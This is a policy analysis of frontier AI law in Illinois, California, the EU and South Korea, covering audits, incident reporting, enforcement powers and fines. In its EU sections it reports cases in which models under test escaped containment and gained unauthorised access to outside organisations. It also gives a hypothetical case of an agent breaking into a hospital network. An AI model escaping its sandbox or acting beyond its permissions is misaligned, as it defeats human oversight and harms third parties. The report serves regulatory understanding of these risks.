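From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an outside body each year to check whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, release reports and related disclosures. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this audit as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

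The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Those limits make sense for secrets such as model weights, but an auditor without notes could have trouble defending a disputed finding.

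The report must describe the methods used, any conflicts of interest and any material departures from the act, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The act entitles the state's emergency management agency and attorney general only to the redacted version, but the developer must keep the full report, and an investigator might be able to obtain it later.

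Suppose a company promises in its framework to finish its biological weapons tests before every release. The auditor compares the test records with the release dates and finds that one model went on sale four days before its tests ended. The auditor would report this as a departure from the framework, include the company's explanation and recommend a fix. The attorney general could then sue for up to $1 million. The act does not require the company to follow the recommendation or withdraw the model. If the company had promised only to test "where appropriate", the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

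An auditor could also soften its findings to keep a client, since it would have few potential customers, like a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. The ban on payment by results does not remove this temptation, because the developer chooses the next year's auditor. The act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and its penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that ignores a violation faces no fine under it.

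There is good evidence from pollution auditing that such arrangements distort results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other experts repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

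Illinois could adopt the random assignment and central payment fairly easily, since it already collects money from large developers to administer the act. Repeating the auditors' work would be harder than measuring a chimney's smoke a second time, because whether a company has "substantially" followed a vaguely worded framework is partly a matter of opinion.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose a stricter version for the whole country. Approved auditors would apply standards set by a neutral technical body such as NIST, and a model would need a licence based on the audit. To prevent delays, a submitted audit would count as approved after a fixed period. Common standards would stop companies from writing their own tests, which Illinois still mostly allows. Beier and MacCarthy note that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois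 law. The companies may really support audits, but they may also have endorsed the law because a careful company can expect to pass this one.

### Enforcement so far

SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under it. The state's first annual incident report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing whether developers have reported any incidents.

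The most prominent state action against an AI developer is a set of lawsuits against OpenAI. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

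The suits appear to rest mainly on state consumer protection law, which bans misleading claims about a product and is typically the basis for such allegations. The frontier laws could hardly have supported the suits, because New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The alleged harms also happened to individual users, so they do not fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

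The suits show that states can act against AI companies without a special law, at least once people have been harmed. Consumer law is less useful before anyone has been hurt, because a state would usually need a misleading statement or an injured customer to bring a case. SB 53, by contrast, lets California act against a large developer for not publishing a framework.

### The federal order of December 2025

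On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. States with those laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also called for officials to propose a federal law that would override conflicting state rules.

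Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Wiley sees a tension between New York's law and the administration's wish for a single federal framework. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court victory to get rid of one.

No court appears to have blocked any of the three laws under the order. As of 24 October 2026, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the start date for New York's transparency rules.

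A federal challenge could argue that the states are regulating interstate commerce, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. This argument looks fairly weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs whose meat is sold in the state, although most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. The three AI laws likewise apply the same rules to local and out-of-state developers. A pre-emption argument would need a conflicting federal statute, and Congress has not passed one. Challengers may do better by objecting on free-speech grounds to compulsory risk assessments, an objection that federal bills also face.

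Even without a court victory, the threat to funding could deter states that are considering their own frontier laws. But the order did not stop Illinois, which passed the strictest of the three laws about half a year later.

### Do the laws only hold companies to their own promises?

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds that the law aligns with them only partly or vaguely. It calls the law foundational but limited and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

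The main weakness is that a large developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for writing a poor one, if it covers the ten subjects. A company takes on much more legal risk by promising to stop a release at a precise danger level than by promising to "consider appropriate measures". The laws could therefore make some frameworks less specific than when they were voluntary. Illinois's audit does not solve this, because the auditor checks compliance and does not judge whether the framework is strict enough.

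Supporters see disclosure as a first step. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without halting AI development. Both arguments are reasonable, since no legislature in 2025 could have written a good list of required safeguards for the models of late 2026.

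Disclosure can also support lawsuits. New York and Illinois do not let individuals sue under their acts, but an injured person can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. In the hospital example, the patients' lawyers could compare the developer's published framework with what it actually did, and a skipped test would be strong evidence of carelessness. The framework could also help the developer, which might argue that it had followed a public plan that no regulator had objected to.

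The argument about evidence is weaker for incidents than for frameworks, because incident reports stay confidential and the yearly summaries leave out names. Independent researchers will struggle to learn from these summaries which safeguards failed. Officials will learn more, but in California they have limited power to respond. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, so it could require reports of near misses or fuller accounts of incidents without a new statute.

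## European Union: a regulator that can inspect and fine

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, lets the European Commission keep a dangerous model off the market, which neither the American state laws nor Britain's institute can do. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and fine them. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen countries without a frontier developer of their own, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

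The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which has units for safety, for regulation and compliance, and for research and innovation. Only the Commission enforces the Act's duties for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce many of its other rules, such as those on AI in hiring or policing.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Its definition of such a model was heavily criticized as vague, so the Commission narrowed it in guidelines. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the main indicator is that a model was trained with at least 10^23 operations and can generate certain kinds of content, such as text. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that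 build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models outside the upper tier are exempt from the first two duties.

The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, is a risk that is specific to highly capable models, can spread at scale and can significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model can enter this tier in two ways under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*.

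- It has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes this above 10^25 training operations, but tests and benchmarks can also establish it.
- The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

To designate a model by the second route, the Commission considers its size, training data, test results and number of users, among other criteria. It presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the threshold compute, so the compute presumption would not apply, but the Commission could still designate it. This makes the Act less dependent on compute than the American state laws, if officials look for such models.

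A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The AI Office can therefore hear of a model while it is still in training. A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission still designates the model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if it used more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it. Fine-tuning usually uses far less.

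### Four duties and a code

*Article 55* of the Act adds four duties for providers of models in the upper tier. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

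These duties take up only a few lines, which leave unclear how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. A provider following the safety and security chapter takes roughly these steps with a new model.

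1. **Write a framework.** The provider completes a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives it within five business days.
2. **Identify the risks.** The provider always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others specific to the model.
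3. **Analyse them.** The provider evaluates the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The provider compares its results with risk levels defined in advance, leaving a safety margin. It may continue with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable.
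5. **Report.** The AI Office receives a model report by the time of release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. Providers update the report when the risks change materially, and usually every six months for their most capable models.

In the fourth step, the company chooses its own risk levels, as it does under the American state laws. But in the EU, the Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a company has set its levels too high.

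The weak point is that the report is due on release, so the AI Office may have no chance to read it before customers start using the model. The framework arrives earlier, but it describes the company's general method and contains few results for that model.

### Reporting an incident under the Code

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the moment a provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

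| What happened | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

After the first report, the provider sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

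In the earlier example, an AI agent broke into a hospital's network and injured two patients. The provider would have 15 days to report the injuries alone, but the break-in shortens the deadline to five. The provider would also have five days to report a serious breach that hurt no one, or the theft of model weights. The three American states would usually not require a report in either case.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

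The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the list. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

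Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties behind it and demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and access, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

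This arrangement makes the Code stronger than an ordinary voluntary commitment. By not signing, Meta avoided committing to particular steps, but it must still evaluate any model with systemic risk and reduce the dangers. A company that signs gains some predictability, since the AI Office will focus on whether it follows the Code. Signing does not give the company immunity, and breaking the Code could be evidence that it has broken the Act.

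### The enforcement ladder

The Commission's AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers during the year before the Commission's powers began, and it still prefers to start with them. When dialogue is not enough, the Commission can use the following powers.

1. **Requests for information.** The Commission can demand documents, including test results. It must explain why it wants them and set a deadline. Companies that build products on a model can prompt an inquiry by complaining that the model's provider has broken the rules, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* explains.
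2. **Evaluations.** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model when documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk. It must first consult a board of national representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.
3. **Required measures.** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its basic duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*.
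4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can prompt the Commission to investigate a model by sending a "qualified alert" when it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the upper tier. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

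The Commission can sometimes require a stronger measure without first trying a milder one. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Act's wording does not attach this condition to a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still be sceptical of a withdrawal without strong technical evidence.

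The Act calls these measures "requests", but a provider can be fined for ignoring one. The other three grounds for a fine in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are breaking the Act's rules, withholding information or supplying misleading information, and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

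For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million, far more than the American state laws allow. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is instead €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. At a turnover of €50 million, it is 30 per cent. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so a small provider would be unlikely to face that much.

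Under these rules, a provider does not need permission to release a model. The AI Office can try to restrict a model if it learns of a danger early enough, but a provider that hears no objection can go ahead. A recall could not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The provider's rights

The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requires a measure. Under *Article 93*, the provider can use this dialogue to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. If the Commission finds them sufficient, it can make them binding and close the matter. This can solve a problem faster than a contested order, but settlements may be weak if the Commission lacks the expertise to judge what a company offers.

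Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Normally the provider gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes the measure. In an urgent case the Commission can act immediately, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

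Before fining a provider, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and let it reply. The provider can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Going to court does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so a provider that wanted to keep a model on sale during the case would have to ask for an interim order.

These protections are substantial compared with the US government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026. They also give a well-funded company many opportunities to slow an investigation.

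### The first inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to face these powers over safety incidents. OpenAI faced them because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed on 14 October that the office had begun sending requests but did not name the companies. She said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people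 use models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission later asked for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

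On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests to the companies and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would not establish that either company had broken the law, and any fine would come some time later.

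The requests have already let the AI Office question the companies directly, under threat of a fine for misleading answers. Britain could not do this. When Chi Onwurah wrote to ministers about the Hugging Face attack, she had to ask whether any reporting duty applied.

### Does the Act cover an escape from a test?

Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. On a plain reading, a company testing an unreleased model in July had no duties under the Act towards Hugging Face or anyone else.

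The Commission has some good replies to the argument that the AI Act's research exclusion exempts everything before a model's release. According to recital 97 in the Act's explanatory preamble, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), the exclusion does not remove the duty to comply once the model goes on the market. Article 55 also requires providers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a recital cannot override the Act's articles.

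Another possible argument relies on the exemption's exception for "testing in real world conditions", but this does not fit well when an agent breaks out of a simulation by accident and attacks real companies. Although the attack affects the real world, the Act defines this kind of testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

Much therefore depends on which model escaped and what happened to it afterwards.

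- If the model was already on sale in the EU, the exemption should not apply, because it covers only the time before release. The company might argue that it was testing a new model, but the guidelines count later versions built on the same main training run as the same model.
- If the model went on sale after the incident, the Commission would struggle to punish the escape itself. It could still ask whether the company took the escape into account when it assessed the model's risks and approved the release.
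- If the model never went on sale, the Act probably offers little. The Commission might argue that the company's internal use was essential to its commercial services, which can count as putting a model on the market, but a short test would be a poor example.

The second approach looks the most promising for an unreleased model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is similar but places the failure earlier. The Commission could also fine a company for giving it false information about a model within its jurisdiction, whatever the courts decided about the escape.

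Virkkunen has said that the Act already covers AI agents because it is technology-neutral, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). This is a good answer to the claim that agents are too new for the law, but it does not settle when a company's duties begin. Both incidents may have occurred before the models were released. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU would need to amend the Act to govern how companies contain models at that stage.

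### Is enforcement too slow?

Critics of the Act often point to its delays. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone most rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the technical standards for these rules were not ready, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied to exempt regulated products from the Act altogether. The postponement did not affect the powers over general-purpose models (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

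The complaint about speed is stronger for the July incidents, because the Commission got its powers within weeks of them but may not open formal investigations until the new year. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party group as the Commission's president. He said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

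Enforcement of another EU law suggests that a final decision could take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. At a similar pace, a decision here would come at the end of 2028, and the models in question would probably be obsolete by then.

In AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU replies that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of huge fines or even bans. This argument has some merit, because companies have to write frameworks and reports whether or not the Commission ever investigates them, and a request for information can change a company's behaviour long before a fine does. But the threat will weaken if companies come to believe the Commission will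 not carry it out.

### Forty people for the most advanced models

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, citing Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The New York Times still put the unit at about 40 people in late September, and reported that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement.

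A unit of 40 is small for this job. If an evaluation took a team of 12, three at once would occupy almost the entire unit, and staff also have to read the frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The office can appoint outside experts and draw on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Even so, the Commission lacked the means to test many models when it gained the right to test them. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan*, Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, which she hopes to have in operation by 2027.

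A shortage of testers matters more because much of the system relies on companies' own reports. In November, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about compute and test results. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary. The capacity to verify claims seems more urgent, because a fine based on poor technical evidence might not survive in court.

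### Washington and the cost to European firms

Both companies under scrutiny are American, and the Trump administration opposes foreign regulation of American technology. After the fine on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for reasons like these.

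The Commission has not openly backed down. Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the rules while seeking an international agreement, and EU leaders hope that the Democrats' victories in the November elections will make one more likely. But the commissioners who would approve a large fine are politicians who must also discuss trade and defence with Washington. Published findings would let outsiders see whether the Commission had dropped a strong case or a weak one.

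The other political worry is that the rules hold back Europe's own companies. In July 2025 dozens of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models. Mistral signed the Code of Practice soon afterwards. Schwab and colleagues place Mistral's models below 10^26 operations, based on estimated compute, but the EU's threshold for the upper tier is ten times lower, so a European developer can reach it well before catching up with the American leaders. Raising the threshold would relieve smaller developers, but it could exempt efficient models that are dangerous.

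How much the rules disadvantage European firms depends partly on whether their rivals follow them only in Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers, which is cheap compared with training. The other is that the Code's safety measures change the model itself, and separate versions for each market would cost so much that signatories will apply the measures worldwide. The second view seems more plausible for tests and weight security, which a company cannot easily confine to one market. In that case, American signatories bear much the same costs as European ones, with far more revenue to cover them.

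## South Korea: a safety institute written into law

South Korea's AI Basic Act provides for a national safety institute and places safety duties on the companies behind very large AI systems. The text of the Act goes further than anything in Britain or in American federal law. But when it took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed no model in the world met the criteria for the safety duties, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

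Officials' claim that South Korea's duties were a world first is hard to accept, since the EU's duties had applied for more than five months by then and California's for three weeks.

Much of the Act promotes the Korean AI industry, with support for research, data centres and start-ups. The president signed the decree that fills in its details only the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). The official English list of articles from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) runs to 43, of which these matter most for safety:

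| Article | Subject |
|---|---|
| 12 | The AI Safety Institute |
| 31 | Telling users about AI and labelling AI-generated content |
| 32 | Safety duties above a compute threshold |
| 33–35 | "High-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending |
| 36 | Representatives of foreign companies |
| 40 | Investigations and orders |
| 43 | Fines |

Article 12 lets the minister of science and ICT establish the institute. A summary by Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), lists six tasks:

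- defining and analysing safety risks
- research on safety policy
- research on standards and methods for evaluating safety
- research on safety technology and standardisation
- international exchange and cooperation
- support for the safe operation of AI systems

None of these tasks comes with a right to obtain a model. The article also permits, but does not require, the minister to set up the institute and the government to fund it, so a future government could cut off its funding without breaking the law. The institute opened on 27 November 2024, before the Act became law, as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.

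### A duty that may apply to nobody

Article 32 requires a company to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of a covered AI system. The company must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the minister, but the Act does not require the minister's approval before release.

These duties apply only to systems that meet three criteria in Article 24 of the decree, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

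1. Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
2. It uses cutting-edge AI technology.
3. It is likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights.

The ministry said in its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it set the first figure after considering foreign rules, including the American use of 10^26, and advances in the technology. It added the other criteria so that a large amount of compute alone would not bring a system under the duties.

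In January, the government believed that no model qualified, and it does not appear to have published a newer assessment. The strongest models released since then have very probably used more than 10^26 operations, so whether they qualify depends mainly on the third test. That test is poorly suited to some of the dangers that worry legislators most. A model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens people's lives, but a company could argue that the attack is not a "likely" effect of its model.

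If no model meets all three tests, Article 32 requires no assessments and the minister receives no results. The ministry then learns less about frontier models than California does, because California's law uses the same compute threshold but has no test of likely impact.

South Korea's government can fix this more easily than California's could. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, so the government could lower it without a vote in the National Assembly.

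### From a breach to a fine

Enforcing the safety duties takes several steps.

1. The ministry finds or suspects a breach, or someone complains about one.
2. It demands documents or sends officials to inspect the company's premises.
3. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it.
4. If the company ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

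The ministry can therefore fine a company for skipping a risk assessment only after the company defies an order. Two other breaches can lead directly to a fine of the same size: failing to tell users in advance that a service uses high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a representative in Korea. The Act's only prison term, of up to three years, is for people who leak or misuse secrets they learn while carrying out official duties under it.

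A company with yearly revenue of $20 billion earns $20,000 in about half a minute. The order probably matters more than the fine, because a company that openly defied the ministry would risk its reputation and its dealings with the Korean government.

The ministry's power to give orders is also limited to addressing breaches. If a developer assessed a dangerous model, took some precautions and filed its results, the ministry could not ban the model because of the results alone. It would have to argue that the developer had failed to reduce the risks as Article 32 requires, and the Act does not say how low the risks must be.

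The duties already apply, but the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US government's International Trade Administration, lists the exceptions as cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and the market.

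### Reaching companies abroad

Most frontier developers are foreign, so Article 36 makes some companies without a Korean address or office appoint a representative who has one. A company has to do this if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or about $662 million.
- Its revenue from AI services that year was at least 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million.
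- It had an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order.

The leading American developers easily pass the first test. The representative submits the results of the Article 32 safety work, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the company's measures for high-impact AI. If the representative breaks the rules on these tasks, the law treats the company as having broken them.

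This gives the ministry someone to contact in Seoul, but its power over companies abroad may still be limited. The representative's listed tasks do not include answering an investigation, and Korean officials cannot easily inspect an office in San Francisco. A company that refused to appoint a representative would face the same maximum fine of 30 million won, which is 0.003 per cent of the revenue in the first test.

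The final decree also has a weaker rule than the draft on when a smaller foreign company needs a representative. The draft required one once the ministry requested information from the company about an incident. The final version requires one only after the company has disobeyed an order and been penalized for it, which would be too late to help in a fast-moving incident.

### What the institute has tested

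By 6 August 2026 the institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. The evaluations included tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The ministry told Money Today for *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) that the institute had tested none of the models before release. The newspaper found that Korea had no legal or institutional channel for officials to receive a model early.

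The ministry pointed instead to its openness after release, saying that very few governments publish evaluations of commercial models and that its institute had published results for Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The comparison understates Britain's openness, because the British institute had already published a test of an OpenAI model that it received before release. The model completed a 32-stage attack on a simulated company network in two of ten attempts.

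In an interview on 19 November, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, described its more recent work, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026). The institute had evaluated models in a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a research body in Singapore. It had also helped Kakao and the National Assembly check AI before putting it to use. Those checks may have come after August, or may have covered services built on models that were already public.

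Kim sees a particular need for tests in Korean, since the same AI can get different safety results in Korean and English. The institute can therefore be useful even when it gets a model late, because a British or American test might miss a safeguard that fails only in Korean. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

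The institute has asked the government for a shared test facility that is cut off from outside networks. The British institute's incident in July is a strong reason to build one. The Korean institute also hopes to open a portal early next year where people can report harm from AI. Eighty volunteers already send the institute examples of errors and risks, which it checks and passes on to the companies concerned.

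Its work also includes a Korean guide to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues. Korean developers may need the guide if they sell such models in Europe.

### Has a statute helped?

Legal status seems to have helped the institute very little in getting access to models. Kim said that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test their models, and that it must secure access through diplomacy and new rules. Developers give the American and British institutes models before release, even though neither institute is established by statute.

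Location and relationships explain this better than law does. The American centre works for a government that can make life difficult for the developers it tests, as it did for Anthropic in June. The British institute started a year earlier than the Korean one and built expertise that developers found useful. Korea has more leverage over its own companies, particularly those that want public money. The foundation model programme may therefore have given the institute more access than Article 12 did.

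The institute's influence is also indirect, because it supplies evidence and companies and the government decide how to use it. Kim stressed that it neither approves nor halts releases, and the same is true of almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. Results under Article 32 go to the minister, who could ask the institute to examine them, but the Article 32 duty currently applies to no one.

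Korea's experience shows a risk for the American bills that would give CAISI a legal basis. A statute can protect an institute's mandate and make its budget easier to defend, but unless it also grants a right to examine models, the institute still has to negotiate access with each developer.

### Too weak, too narrow or too vague?

Critics who want a stronger law can point to its narrow coverage as well as its fines. In January the government said no Korean service counted as high-impact AI, because it read the category as covering only fully automated systems. Driverless cars might qualify later. No model fell under Article 32 either, so the Act's two heavier sets of duties applied to almost nothing when they took effect.

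The lawyer Lee Keun-woo reads the high-impact category more broadly in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026). He argues that if a recruiter simply adopts an AI system's ranking of applicants, the system probably still counts as high-impact, even if a person is named as the decision-maker. His reading seems better suited to the law's purpose, because otherwise a company could avoid the duties by having an employee click "approve".

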